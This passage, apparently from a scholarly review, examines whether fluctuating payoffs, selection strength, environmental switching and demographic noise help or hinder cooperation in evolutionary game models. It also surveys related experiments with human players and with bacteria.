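Individuals who stay through a bad period keep their strategy, so one such period can never reduce the cooperators' share by more than the fraction φ. While cooperators are rare, their gains in a good period have no similar limit. The storage effect in ecology relies on a similar buffer, in which long-lived adults carry a species through bad years.

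The result for φ = 1 also depends on exponential fitness. If fitness is linear in payoff, its logarithm rises less steeply as payoff increases, so fluctuations lower long-run growth. Cooperators can then benefit from shocks that affect defectors more, even when each generation completely replaces the last.

### Fluctuations that change the game

In Stollmeier and Nagler's model, payoffs vary between generations, but everyone in a generation faces the same payoff table. Individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoff plus a constant background fitness b. Two strategies can coexist if their fitness has the same geometric mean over time. Their ordinary average payoffs then usually differ, so Stollmeier and Nagler call such states "unfair".

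One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma with b = 10, in which only the payoff for mutual defection fluctuates:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 2 + σ or 2 − σ, in alternate generations |

A rare cooperator among defectors has a fitness of 11 in every generation. The defectors have a fitness of 12 + σ in good generations and 12 − σ in bad ones, with a product of 144 − σ². Cooperators spread when this product is less than 11², which requires σ to exceed √23, or about 4.8. A rare defector among cooperators still does better than they do, with a fitness of 14 against 13. Each strategy therefore spreads when rare, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a Hawk-Dove game.

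In the model's equations, the share of cooperators alternates between 54 and 46 percent when σ = 8. Defectors earn an average of 2.67 and cooperators 2.00, but neither strategy displaces the other.

Larger fluctuations are needed when the background fitness b is higher, because the same payoff swing is then a smaller proportion of total fitness. The general condition is σ² > 2b + 3, so raising b from 10 to 100 raises the threshold for σ from 4.8 to 14.2.

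Fluctuations can also destroy cooperation. In another example, Stollmeier and Nagler started with a Hawk-Dove game in which the two strategies coexist, and let several payoffs alternate, including what a cooperator gets against a defector. When σ exceeded about 4.07, the population could also end up with only defectors, depending on where it started. Above 6.4, full defection was the only stable outcome. The fluctuations made cooperation the riskier choice when defectors were common.

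A fluctuation that adds the same amount to both strategies' payoffs against a given opponent does not move the equilibrium. In another of their examples, the shape of the noise mattered little. Alternating, two-valued, uniform and normally distributed payoffs with the same σ produced similar long-run shares of the strategies, both when each generation replaced the last and under the birth-death update.

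### Resistance to new strategies

Stollmeier and Nagler point out that unfair mixtures are open to invasion by new strategies, including some that hedge against bad periods. Zheng, Li, Lessard and Tao developed a suitable test for invasions in *Evolutionary stability concepts in a stochastic environment* (2017). They call a strategy stochastically evolutionarily stable if mutants die out with a probability that approaches 1 as their initial share shrinks.

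*Stochastic Evolutionary Stability under Random Payoffs* (Kroumi, 2026) sets out the test for whether residents resist a very rare mutant when the whole population is replaced every generation. The test uses the logarithm of the ratio of the mutant's fitness to the residents' fitness, averaged over all environments. The residents resist the mutant if this average is negative, but not if it is positive. By this test, defectors always have the advantage over cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma with exponential fitness. In Stollmeier and Nagler's game, the test again gives the threshold of 4.8.

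*Noise-induced stochastic Nash equilibrium* (2023) used the same geometric-mean comparison to define an equilibrium for games with random payoffs. *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks* (2025) drew on the work of Zheng and colleagues to study stability when players change their own environment.

Kroumi proved that a mutant can match an equilibrium strategy's long-run growth only by having the same fitness against it in practically every environment. Stability then depends on what happens as mutants begin to meet one another. Even if the residents win, the mutants' share may fall slowly, to about 1/(Ht) after t generations, where H is the residents' average relative advantage in encounters with mutants. At H = 0.1, mutants would still make up about 1 percent of the population after 1,000 generations. A researcher who stops a simulation early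 could easily mistake this for coexistence.

Kroumi's conditions also cover strategies that cooperate with a fixed probability, and these do better than pure cooperators in Stollmeier and Nagler's game. Suppose the payoff for mutual defection is now 2 + σ or 2 − σ with equal probability. Among defectors, a type that cooperates with probability λ has an average fitness of 12 − λ ± (1 − λ)σ. Its average payoff is slightly lower than a defector's, but its fitness varies less between good and bad generations. For small λ, this gives it an advantage over defectors once σ² exceeds 12, or σ exceeds about 3.5. Pure cooperators would still die out at that level of noise.

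At σ = 8, only one strategy meets Kroumi's conditions, and it cooperates about 42 percent of the time. Once a whole population uses it, no other fixed strategy can invade. It could also invade the unfair mixture of pure cooperators and defectors, because it spreads its risk across both actions. Cooperating some of the time protects it in generations when mutual defection yields a low payoff, and any benefit to other players is incidental.

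The negative result for exponential fitness and complete replacement also need not hold for a type that hedges. If each individual picks one action for life and cooperates with probability λ, the type's fitness relative to pure defectors is 1 − λ + λe^(sΔ). This is the formula for partial replacement with λ in place of φ. Strong enough shocks can therefore let this type spread among defectors, even though a type that always cooperates would die out.

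## Does a changing environment help cooperators take over a finite population?

A finite population without mutation or newcomers always ends in fixation, so the long-run share of cooperators is either 0 or 1. Researchers therefore ask how likely each strategy is to take over, and how soon.

### The chance of taking over

Suppose a population of N has i cooperators, and let γ_i be the probability that the next event removes a cooperator, divided by the probability that it adds one. A single cooperator among defectors then takes over with probability

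φ_C = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_(N−1)).

If payoffs have no influence, every γ_i is 1 and the formula gives the neutral benchmark, 1/N. Selection favours a lone mutant if its chance of taking over is above 1/N and opposes it if the chance is below.

For the birth-death update with exponential fitness, γ_i is exp[s(π_D − π_C)]. In a population of five with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, averaged over all five members, defectors earn 1 + i/5 more than cooperators. At s = 0.1, the four ratios are e^0.12, e^0.14, e^0.16 and e^0.18, and the sum in the formula is 6.77. A lone cooperator has a 14.8 percent chance of taking over, compared with a neutral 20 percent, and a lone defector among four cooperators has a 26.9 percent chance. In a population of 50, the neutral chance is 2 percent. A lone defector has a 17 percent chance, but a lone cooperator has only a 0.011 percent chance, because the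 formula includes 49 unfavourable ratios instead of four.

One can ask whether a lone cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a neutral mutant, whether a lone defector is less likely to do so than a neutral mutant, and whether the cooperator's chance exceeds the defector's. The answers can differ. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, distinguish eight selection scenarios for two strategies, compared with three in an infinite population, and the same payoffs can lead to different scenarios at different population sizes.

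### Payoffs that change every generation

In *Randomized matrix games in a finite population*, Li and Lessard (2020) calculated fixation probabilities for a prisoner's dilemma with random payoffs. In their basic case, the payoffs to cooperation and defection vary independently from one generation to the next, and everyone in a generation faces the same payoffs. The payoffs' means and variances are both of order 1/N, so selection, external noise and demographic noise are about equally important.

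The effect of the shocks follows from a short calculation. Let each individual's chance of survival be proportional to 1 plus its payoff, and let a new generation replace the old one completely. Write μ_C/N and V_C/N for the mean and variance of the cooperators' average payoff, and μ_D/N and V_D/N for the defectors'. The share of cooperators, x, then changes per generation by an average of

(1/N) x(1 − x)[μ_C − μ_D + (1 − x)V_D − xV_C].

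Variance in the defectors' payoffs helps cooperators because success depends on fitness relative to the population average, as it does in the birth-death update with linear fitness. The effect is strongest when defectors are common. It comes from the changing environment and would also occur in an infinite population.

The simplest example is a game in which defecting pays c/N more on average, whatever the other player does. The cooperators' payoffs are constant, and each of the defectors' two payoffs varies independently with variance V/N. For small c and V, the equation gives these conditions:

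| Test | Variance V needed |
|---|---|
| A lone cooperator beats the neutral chance | More than 2.1c |
| A lone cooperator has a better chance than a lone defector | More than 3c |
| A lone defector falls below the neutral chance | More than 5c |

If all four payoffs vary independently, a lone cooperator has a better chance than a lone defector when

3(V_DD − V_CC) + (V_DC − V_CD) > 12c,

where V_DC/N, for instance, is the variance of a defector's payoff against a cooperator. Variation in meetings between players of the same type counts three times as much, because such meetings dominate when a type is common. If all four variances are equal they cancel, and neither strategy gains on the other. Both lone mutants then have a better chance than they would without noise, since the shocks favour whichever strategy is rare, as in the model of Wang and colleagues.

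These thresholds don't depend on the population size, because the payoff advantage and the variances are both divided by N. Population size affects only how much the fixation probabilities differ from 1/N. The noise has to be large compared with the advantage of defecting. With N = 1,000 and c = 0.1, defectors get a payoff only 0.0001 higher, but the standard deviation of their payoffs must be almost 0.015 before a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant.

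Li and Lessard also examined a game in which both the cost of cooperating and the benefit to the other player are random. This game favours cooperation only if cost and benefit vary together strongly enough. In the same kind of calculation, a lone cooperator has a better chance of taking over the population than a lone defector if the covariance of cost and benefit exceeds the variance of the cost by more than twice the average cost. The cost is then high mainly in generations when everyone's payoff is high and a given cost therefore matters less.

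Kroumi, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Variability in Payoffs on Conditions for the Evolution of Cooperation*, found the same pattern in small populations where individuals are replaced one at a time. Cooperators' chances improved when payoffs to defection varied more and payoffs to cooperation varied less. For games with more than two players, Kroumi, Martin and Lessard (2022), in *Evolution of cooperation with respect to fixation probabilities in multi-player games*, showed that a lone cooperator's chance of taking over rises with the covariance between any two of the defectors' payoffs.

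Dividing the population into groups can strengthen the effect. In Kroumi and Lessard's *Evolutionary game with stochastic payoffs in a finite island model* (2023), individuals interact only within their own group. Some groups die out in each generation, and migrants from the whole population refill them. When such extinctions are rare, group members tend to be related. Differences in payoff variability then help cooperators more, especially differences between the payoffs a cooperator and a defector receive when they meet.

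### Fluctuating selection

Shocks can also make fixation more likely without favouring either strategy on average. In *Cooperation dilemma in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, Assaf, Mobilia and Roberts (2013) let the intensity of selection fluctuate in a well-mixed population. Individuals play the donation game, with cost of cooperation c, and are born and die one at a time. The intensity has mean s₀ and standard deviation σ, and each deviation from the mean fades over about τ generations.

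Their runs began with a share x₀ of cooperators, usually between 10 and 30 percent, so the neutral chance of fixation is x₀ instead of 1/N. With constant selection, the cooperators' chance is roughly exp[−Ns₀c(1 − x₀)], which falls exponentially as the population grows. If the shocks fade much faster than selection acts, which takes about 1/s₀ generations, the result becomes

ln φ ≈ −N ∫ cs₀ du / [1 + c²Nσ²τ u(1 − u)],

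with the integral running from x₀ to 1. The formula leaves out a factor that changes slowly with the parameters, but it agreed very well with their simulations.

For c = 1, s₀ = σ = 0.01, τ = 30 and 25 percent cooperators at the start, the two formulas give:

| Population size N | Constant selection | Fluctuating selection |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 43 | 1 in 19 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 130 |
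| 2,000 | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 1,700 |
| 4,000 | 1 in 11 trillion | 1 in 29,000 |

Under fluctuating selection, the chance that cooperators take over a large population falls only as a power of the population size N, here about N^(−3.3). Simulations with the same predicted exponent gave N^(−3.4).

A random walk explains the difference. Under fast shocks, ln[x/(1 − x)] drifts towards defection by cs₀ per generation, while its variance grows by 2c²σ²τ per generation. Such a walk moves a distance L against the drift with probability exp[−s₀L/(cσ²τ)]. The shocks have to carry the population only until about 1/(c²σ²τ) defectors are left, because below that number demographic noise is stronger than the shocks and can remove the rest. The distance to that point grows with the logarithm of N, so the probability becomes a power of N. If a run starts with very few cooperators, demographic noise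 must first happen to increase their number. The shocks then have to carry the population about twice as far, which doubles the exponent.

The two kinds of randomness therefore reinforce each other here, but cooperators remain at a great disadvantage. At N = 2,000 their chance of taking over is 0.06 percent, compared with 25 percent without selection. With σ = s₀, the intensity of selection also falls below zero 16 percent of the time. Individuals with lower payoffs then reproduce more, so the environment temporarily favours cooperators.

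Assaf and colleagues also considered a fluctuating cost that stays positive, so that defectors always have the advantage. For strong noise, they again derived a power law for the cooperators' chance of taking over, but the exponent can be very large. With an intensity of selection of 0.01, an average cost of 1, a standard deviation of 0.125 and shocks that last 30 generations, the chance is roughly N^(−213). The formula holds only for populations well above 20,000, so in practice cooperators have no chance. The large improvement in the table depends on fluctuations strong enough to reverse selection.

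Slower fluctuations work differently. When they last much longer than 1/s₀ generations, selection is almost constant while the population decides between the strategies, and cooperators win mostly in runs where it happens to be weak. With N = 1,000, s₀ = 0.01, σ = 0.002 and 25 percent cooperators, averaging the constant-selection formula over normally distributed intensities roughly triples their chance. (The paper's printed formula gives a larger increase, apparently because a factor of one half is missing from the exponent.)

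If slow fluctuations are also strong, cooperators take over when selection turns in their favour before they die out. Their chance of doing so is proportional to 1/τ, and demographic noise hardly matters. Because the chance rises with τ for fast shocks and falls with τ for strong, slow ones, it is highest at an intermediate duration, on the order of 1/s₀ generations. The decline at long durations depends on the derivation's assumption that every run starts at the average intensity. If the starting intensity were random, with σ = s₀, selection would favour cooperators at the start of 16 percent of runs, and would continue to favour them if change were very slow.

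### Switching between two games

Ashcroft, Altrock and Galla (2014), in *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments*, studied an environment that switches randomly between two states, regardless of what the population does. The game favours whichever strategy is rare in the first state, as in a snowdrift game, and whichever is common in the second, as in a stag hunt. In the main example there are 50 individuals, the intensity of selection is 0.5, and two players with the same strategy always earn 1 each. When a mutant meets a resident, the mutant earns 1.5 and the resident 1.9 in the first state; in the second, the mutant earns 0.5 and the resident 0.1.

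A lone mutant was most likely to take over when the environment spent about half its time in each state, and its chance could be higher than in either state alone. The formula for φ, applied to these payoffs, gives an idea of the sizes involved:

| Environment | Chance that a lone mutant takes over |
|---|---|
| Always favours the rare strategy | 0.22% |
| Always favours the common strategy | 0.56% |
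| Very fast switching, half the time in each | 2.05% |
| No selection | 2% |

Ashcroft and colleagues explain that the first game protects a mutant while it is rare, and the second helps it to eliminate the last residents. When switching is fast, a simpler explanation seems to fit. The mutant's payoff advantage in one game equals its disadvantage in the other, so the two games almost cancel and there is hardly any selection. The mutant then takes over through chance births and deaths, and the changing environment helps by removing the selection that would otherwise stop it.

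The advantage of switching depends on the payoffs. In both games, mutants and residents do equally well at a certain mix of strategies, here about 18 mutants. If that number is close to zero, the game that favours the common strategy is better for the mutant than any switching. If it is close to 50, the game that favours the rare strategy is better. Neither game is a prisoner's dilemma. For switching to cancel selection against cooperators in the same way, some states of the environment would have to give cooperators a higher payoff than defectors.

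How fast the environment switches matters less once each of its states lasts fewer than about ten birth-death events, or a fifth of a generation. The population then responds to the average of the two games, and the environment's initial state has little effect. When switching is slower, a mutant does better if it first appears while the environment favours rare strategies.

In larger populations the mutant's chance of fixation is lower, but the peak at roughly equal switching is sharper. In runs that the mutant wins, the time to fixation grows exponentially with the population size N if the environment mostly favours the rare strategy, because selection keeps returning the population to a mixture of the two strategies. If the environment mostly favours the common strategy, the time grows more slowly than N, because a winning mutant has to escape quickly from the low numbers at which selection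 works against it.

With mutation, neither strategy disappears for good. Ashcroft and colleagues set the mutation rate at 2 percent and let each state of the environment last 20 generations on average. The population then often consisted almost entirely of residents, which was not the case under either game alone. This is probably because the first game held the population near 18 mutants and the second then drove it toward all residents or all mutants.

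### When the population size varies

The populations in these models have a fixed size, so cooperators cannot make their population larger by helping one another. Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016) let population size vary in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*. In their model, producers release a substance that speeds up everyone's reproduction, and non-producers use it without contributing. Producing the substance lowers a producer's birth rate by a fraction ε. Producers alone form a population of about N_P, and non-producers alone form a smaller one of about N_D. The environment is constant, and all the noise is demographic.

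If production costs nothing, every individual has the same chance of taking over. A lone producer that enters a population of non-producers therefore succeeds with probability 1/N_D, and a lone non-producer among producers with probability 1/N_P. With N_D = 100 and N_P = 200, these chances are 1 and 0.5 percent. A small cost does not remove the producers' lead. Rewriting the paper's condition in terms of population sizes shows that a lone producer still has the better chance if

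ε < ln(N_P/N_D) / N_D.

In the example, the cost must be below 0.7 percent of the birth rate. If both populations are a hundred times larger, it must be below 0.007 percent.

Large populations can avoid this limit if they consist of many small patches with little movement between them. The formula then uses the sizes of single patches, and the highest tolerable cost doubles because patches of producers also send out more migrants. In a simulation with 10,000 patches, producers increased where equations without noise predicted they would die out. The advantage weakened when individuals moved between patches too often or the shared substance spread too far.

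The result also depends on the starting numbers of each type. If the two types start in equal numbers, they are equally likely to take over when production doesn't reduce fitness, and non-producers are more likely to take over when it does. Producers have an advantage because their population is harder to invade once it has reached its full size. This advantage therefore matters when mutants arrive rarely enough for populations to settle in between.

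Demographic noise can also favour one type directly. In a population of n individuals, suppose each type has its own birth and death rates, and call their sum its turnover. The average rate of change of a type's share is then

x(1 − x)[difference in growth rates − (difference in turnover)/n].

The type with the slower turnover gains because its numbers fluctuate less. Bhat and Guttal call it noise-induced reversal of selection when such effects outweigh the difference in growth. In the model of Constable and colleagues, both types have the same turnover when production does not reduce the producers' birth rate, so the producers' advantage must come from something else.

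Whether this term helps cooperators depends on whether payoffs affect births or deaths. If higher payoffs lead to more births, defectors have faster turnover and the noise puts them at a disadvantage, but if higher payoffs prevent deaths, defectors have slower turnover and benefit. When each birth adds one individual, the correction is only 1/n of the difference in growth. *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* (2022) examines the case where offspring numbers vary widely, which can make the correction much larger. With enough variance in its model, a snowdrift game behaves like a stag hunt, and vice versa.

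In *Stochastic evolutionary games in dynamic populations*, Huang, Hauert and Traulsen (2015) let payoffs determine who survives when two individuals compete. Individuals with high payoffs die less often, so a population of cooperators is larger than a population of defectors and less likely to die out. In a snowdrift game with payoffs of 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.05, about 964 cooperators coexist with about 18 defectors.

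Most of that imbalance arises because Huang and colleagues make the risk of death proportional to the inverse of the payoff, not because of noise. For the same payoffs, the replicator equation predicts 47 percent cooperators. Noise matters afterwards, when the 18 defectors can easily disappear by chance and the population then returns to about 1,000 cooperators. In a prisoner's dilemma, defectors would still tend to replace cooperators first, and would then be left with a smaller, more vulnerable population.

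A changing environment can also alter the population size. Assaf and colleagues point out that fixation mostly depends on the product of population size and intensity of selection, so fluctuations in either can have similar effects. Suppose the environment makes a population alternate between 100 and 1,900 individuals every few generations. The average size is 1,000, but demographic noise is much stronger in the small phases. Over time the population behaves like one with a constant size of 190, the harmonic mean. With s = 0.01, a cost of 1 and 25 percent cooperators at the start, the fluctuations raise the cooperators' chance of taking over from 0.05 percent, at a constant size of 1,000, to about 11 percent. The fluctuations favour neither strategy, and the cooperators' chance remains below the 25 percent they would have without selection.

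## Do experiments with people or microbes show these effects?

Bereby-Meyer and Roth's *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games* (2006) reports the closest test of individual payoff noise. Pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, in cents:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| **Defect** | 17.5 | 7.5 |

Some participants received these amounts. For others, each number was the percentage chance of winning a dollar, so a player in a cooperating pair had a 10.5 percent chance of winning $1 and otherwise got nothing. Each player had a separate lottery. Average payoffs were the same in both versions, but after mutual cooperation the lottery payoff had a standard deviation of 31 cents, more than four times the 7 cents a player gains by defecting.

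In the first experiment, 172 people played 200 games each and changed partners after every game. Cooperation began at a similar rate whether payoffs were fixed or decided by lottery. It fell to about 10 percent within 20 games with fixed payoffs, but took about 180 games to fall that far with lotteries.

Bereby-Meyer and Roth attribute the delay to slower learning. Psychologists have long known that people learn more slowly when an action is rewarded only some of the time, even if the average reward is the same. The lotteries were so large that even after a player had tried each option about 50 times against cooperators, the random error in the difference between their average payoffs would be as large as the true advantage of defecting.

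A third group received fixed payoffs but also saw the results of lotteries that didn't affect their earnings. These participants behaved like those with ordinary fixed payoffs, so having random events to react to doesn't by itself explain the delay.

The result resembles what the models predict for a large well-mixed population, where noise slows the decline of cooperation but cannot stop it. However, the participants saw only their own and their partner's results, and the proposed mechanism is that they learned from their own payoffs rather than by copying successful players.

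### The opposite effect in repeated games

In the second experiment, 198 people played 20 matches of ten games each, keeping the same partner throughout a match. Cooperation can now pay, because a partner can reward it in the next game. The percentages of players who cooperated changed as follows between the first match and the last:

| Payoffs | First game of a match | Tenth game of a match |
|---|---|---|
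| Fixed | 61 → 93 | 22 → 7 |
| Fixed, with irrelevant lotteries shown | 61 → 92 | 26 → 4 |
| Lottery | 40 → 48 | 40 → 10 |

With fixed payoffs, players learned to cooperate early in a match and defect at the end. Players with lottery payoffs also learned to defect at the end, but their small rise in early cooperation was not statistically significant. The lottery groups started with less cooperation, which might have held them back. But two of the fixed-payoff sessions started at 50 percent, the same as one of the lottery sessions, and only the fixed-payoff sessions improved.

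After both players cooperated, 83 percent of lottery winners cooperated again, compared with 68 percent of losers. Almost nine in ten cooperators lose the lottery after mutual cooperation, so about 70 percent continue on average, compared with about 85 percent in the group with irrelevant lotteries. If partners decide independently, both continue about 48 percent of the time when the lottery matters and 73 percent when it doesn't, a difference of 25 percentage points for pairs compared with about 15 for individuals.

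Risk aversion cannot easily explain both experiments, because it should have reduced cooperation in both. Bereby-Meyer and Roth also considered envy, since one cooperator may win while the other loses. But losers whose partners had won cooperated again 79 percent of the time, almost as often as players in pairs where both had won.

None of this tests whether noise rescues cooperators on a lattice, where players have no memory of their partners. The experiment used only one level of noise, so it could not have shown whether cooperation peaks at an intermediate level. Its incentives were also far outside the range of Perc's result. Cooperating cost 7 cents and gave the other player 10, whereas Perc's cooperators needed a benefit about 155 times the cost. Relative to the gain from mutual cooperation, the lottery noise was about 50 times as strong as the noise that worked best in his simulations.

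### People on a lattice

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, replaced simulated players with real people. They divided 400 students into groups of 16 and arranged each group on a four-by-four lattice whose opposite edges were joined. Everyone played 25 rounds against four neighbours and saw the neighbours' choices and earnings after each round. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten they changed every round. The payoffs were fixed, so the experiment had no external noise and measured randomness in people's choices.

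About 70 percent of players cooperated at the start in both versions, and cooperation then declined. Fixed neighbours made no significant difference, and cooperators did not form stable clusters.

These payoffs would have let clusters of cooperators grow if everyone had copied the best-paid player nearby. Along a straight front, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns €0.90 and the defector opposite earns €0.70. But only 62 percent of choices matched this rule at the start. The share that did not match fell by about 4 percent per round, to roughly 15 percent by the end.

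Players often switched even when all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had. Cooperators did so 28 percent of the time and defectors 25 percent, though the cooperator figure is less certain because it comes from only 45 cases, against 1,400 for defectors. These spontaneous switches resemble mutation, or the frequency noise of the 2004 model, because they bring cooperators back into places where none remain. They are not imitation noise in the strict sense, because the players had no different strategy to copy.

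Traulsen and colleagues reproduced the average level of cooperation with a simple simulation in which players either chose at random or copied the neighbour with the highest payoff. Random choices made up 76 percent of the total at first and about 30 percent in the last round. With so much randomness, simulated groups with fixed and changing neighbours also behaved almost identically.

*The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the experiment, limits the conclusion to the time spans that experiments can cover. Because random choices become rarer, clusters might have a better chance later. At the measured rate of decline, random choices would take about 70 rounds to fall to 5 percent.

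The experiment is a weak test of the lattice models that use the Fermi rule, because those models do not predict cooperation here either. Cooperating costs €0.10 and gives the neighbour €0.30, so the temptation r is 0.5, and in Hauert and Szabó's simulations cooperators vanished when r exceeded 0.021. The students' behaviour does, however, contradict the assumption that people nearly always copy the best-paid player they can see.

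### Do people copy better-paid neighbours?

Payoff noise can act through imitation only if people consider what others earn. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, re-examined the individual decisions of 400 players in 15 fixed and ten changing groups. They found that people updated their strategies in the same way in both kinds of group, but did not follow the popular rules that produce cooperation in simulations.

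*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* describes an experiment on a larger lattice of 13 by 13 players. More than 70 percent of actions were consistent with copying the best-paid neighbour, but many would be by chance, since players had only two actions to choose from. In simulations where everyone followed this rule, cooperation ended up at either zero or near 100 percent, never at the level observed in the experiment.

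Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested the question more directly. They had 144 people play 50 rounds on four-by-four lattices. Everyone saw their neighbours' choices, but only 80 players also saw their neighbours' earnings.

Cooperation fell from about 50 to 30 percent within ten rounds in both versions of the experiment, and its distribution across players did not differ significantly. But players' decisions depended more on their neighbours' earnings when they could see them. A neighbour's ten-point advantage then raised the odds of switching by about 90 percent, compared with about 30 percent when earnings were hidden. Some relation remains in the hidden version because players can tell from their own score when they are earning little.

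This is the best evidence here that people imitate success, though its tiny p-values make it look more certain than it is. Grujić and Lenaerts treated every decision as a separate data point, although each person made 50 and reacted to the same few neighbours. They also note that a large payoff gap might provoke an emotional response instead of deliberate imitation. In their other estimates, neighbours mattered much less than habit. A player who had just cooperated was about 35 percentage points more likely to cooperate again, while each cooperating neighbour added less than 3 points.

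A rough conversion puts both lattice experiments on the scale of the simulations, where one more cooperating neighbour adds about 1 to a player's payoff. If payoffs are in euros, the selection intensity of 1.20 that Traulsen and colleagues fitted corresponds to a K of about 2.8. Grujić and Lenaerts' estimates for visible earnings give a K of about 3.1. These values ignore the players' tendency to stay with their current choice, but they are similar enough that the order of magnitude is probably right.

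A K of 3 is about nine times the value that is best for cooperators on a square lattice. By the earlier formula for combining the two kinds of noise, payoff noise of σ = 0.20 almost quadruples the effective K when K is 0.1, as in Perc's simulations, but raises it only to 3.02 when K is 3. An experimenter who added Perc's noise to a lattice game with people should therefore expect not to see the effect he found, and much stronger noise would probably reduce cooperation.

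### Losses that hit a whole group

An experiment with 280 students in Hamburg used losses that partly resemble the shared shocks of Wang and colleagues. Köke, Lange and Nicklisch ran the sessions in 2014 and reported them in *Cooperative protection against stochastic losses* (2026). Groups of four played repeated games in which cooperating cost 5 tokens and protected the whole group against a loss that hit either all four members or none.

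The researchers compared several forms of protection with the same average effect. In each version, a player who cooperated gave up 3 tokens on average if the others' choices stayed the same. The versions differed in how much this amount varied:

| Effect of each cooperator | What cooperating did to the player's own payoff | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces a certain loss by 2 | Always −3 | 26% |
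| Reduces by 4 a loss that occurs half the time | −1 or −5, equally likely | 38% |
| Reduces the chance of losing 20 by 10 percentage points | +15 one time in ten, otherwise −5 | 59% |

The standard deviations in the middle column are 0, 2 and 6 tokens, so cooperation rose with the variability of the payoff difference. This is only weak support for the models of common shocks. The gap between 26 and 38 percent was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Only the last version clearly stood out, and it also let players prevent a loss altogether, which may appeal to them for other reasons.

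The mechanism must also be different. Within a group, a cooperator always earned exactly 5 tokens less than a defector, whether or not the loss occurred. In the model of Wang and colleagues, a shock that changes everyone's payoff equally has no effect on which strategy spreads. Similarly, the random losses would not have changed whom people copied if they copied better-paid members of their group.

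The students reacted to random losses. When cooperation reduced the size of a loss, 73 percent of cooperators continued cooperating after a period without a loss and 61 percent after a period with one. When cooperation instead reduced the probability of a loss, the figures were 89 and 80 percent. Köke and colleagues conclude that players judge their choices with hindsight, even though a past loss contains no information about the next one. In their statistical model, losses also made defectors more likely to start cooperating. In the raw figures, this effect appears only when cooperation reduced the probability of a loss. In that case, 24 percent of defectors switched after a loss and 13 percent otherwise.

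*Cooperation in the face of disaster* (Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines. Groups of four repeatedly decided how much to pay into a common pot. In some groups, a random check could happen in any round, and members could lose all their earnings so far if the group had paid in less than a required amount. These groups contributed 27 percent more than groups without checks, and their contributions rose over time instead of falling.

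Randomness probably doesn't explain the high cooperation. The checks punish groups that contribute too little, so they change the incentives as well as the variability of payoffs. Extra sessions in Sweden help separate the two effects. Contributions were higher when the probability of a check was 70 percent than when it was 40 percent, and did not differ significantly between 70 and 100 percent. Cooperation was still high at 100 percent, when a check came every round and its timing was certain.

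### Disturbance and food supply in bacteria

With microbes, experimenters can measure which strains spread without asking how anyone makes decisions. A common example is *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can form a mat, or biofilm, on the surface of a liquid. Wrinkled cells produce the material that holds the mat together and gives access to oxygen. Smooth cells arise from them by mutation and can live in the mat without contributing.

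Brockhurst (2007), in *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms*, disturbed populations of cooperators and cheats every four days and let between a thousand and a hundred million cells survive each time. Cheats became more common when more cells survived. Brockhurst's explanation is that small groups of survivors produce populations of close relatives, in which cooperators mostly help other cooperators.

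When numbers are small, new cheats can also disappear by chance. If one cell in a million is a cheat, a random sample of a hundred million cells will contain about a hundred cheats, but a sample of a thousand will contain one only about 0.1 percent of the time. The experiment therefore tested a form of demographic noise. It did not test unpredictable disturbances, because its disturbances came on a regular schedule.

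In the same species, biofilm-forming cells are most common when disturbances come at an intermediate rate. When disturbances are rare, cheats have time to accumulate, and when they are very frequent, the population stays too sparse for a biofilm to be worthwhile. This curve has the same shape as Perc's, but the explanation depends on the time between disturbances and does not require chance. The peak is not general, either. In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which cooperates by releasing an iron-collecting molecule, regular disturbance raised production of the molecule in some strains, lowered it in others and made no difference in the rest.

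Food supply can change how much cooperating slows a bacterium's growth. In *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria*, Brockhurst, Buckling and colleagues (2008) grew *P. fluorescens* for 16 days at five nutrient levels, from an eighth to twice the standard concentration. The share of cooperators, the cells that form biofilms, rose with the supply. To find out why, the researchers shook the tubes so that no biofilm could form and cooperation brought no benefit. Cooperators still grew more slowly than the non-cooperating smooth cells, but the difference shrank with more nutrients.

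They found the same trend for the iron-collecting molecules of *P. aeruginosa*, although cooperators never became fitter than cheats within a population. Each population had a constant nutrient level, so these experiments test the effect of a richer environment on cooperation, not of fluctuations. The results do support one assumption of the fluctuating-environment models, that the cost of cooperating can depend on the state of the environment.

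More recent microbial experiments also control conditions instead of randomising them. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) examines how past conditions affect cheating. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* (2026) varies the density of yeast populations to change how often cells meet.

The clearest microbial example of coexistence in a changing environment does not involve cooperation. The review *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* describes populations of *E. coli* that spent about 20,000 generations in an environment where glucose was plentiful and then ran out each day. Two types emerged and persisted together, one that grew better on glucose and another that could keep growing after it was gone. As in Chen and colleagues' model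 of a shared resource, each type had an advantage during part of the cycle. But the cycle was regular, so testing whether unpredictability makes coexistence easier or harder would require a comparison with irregular cycles of the same average length.
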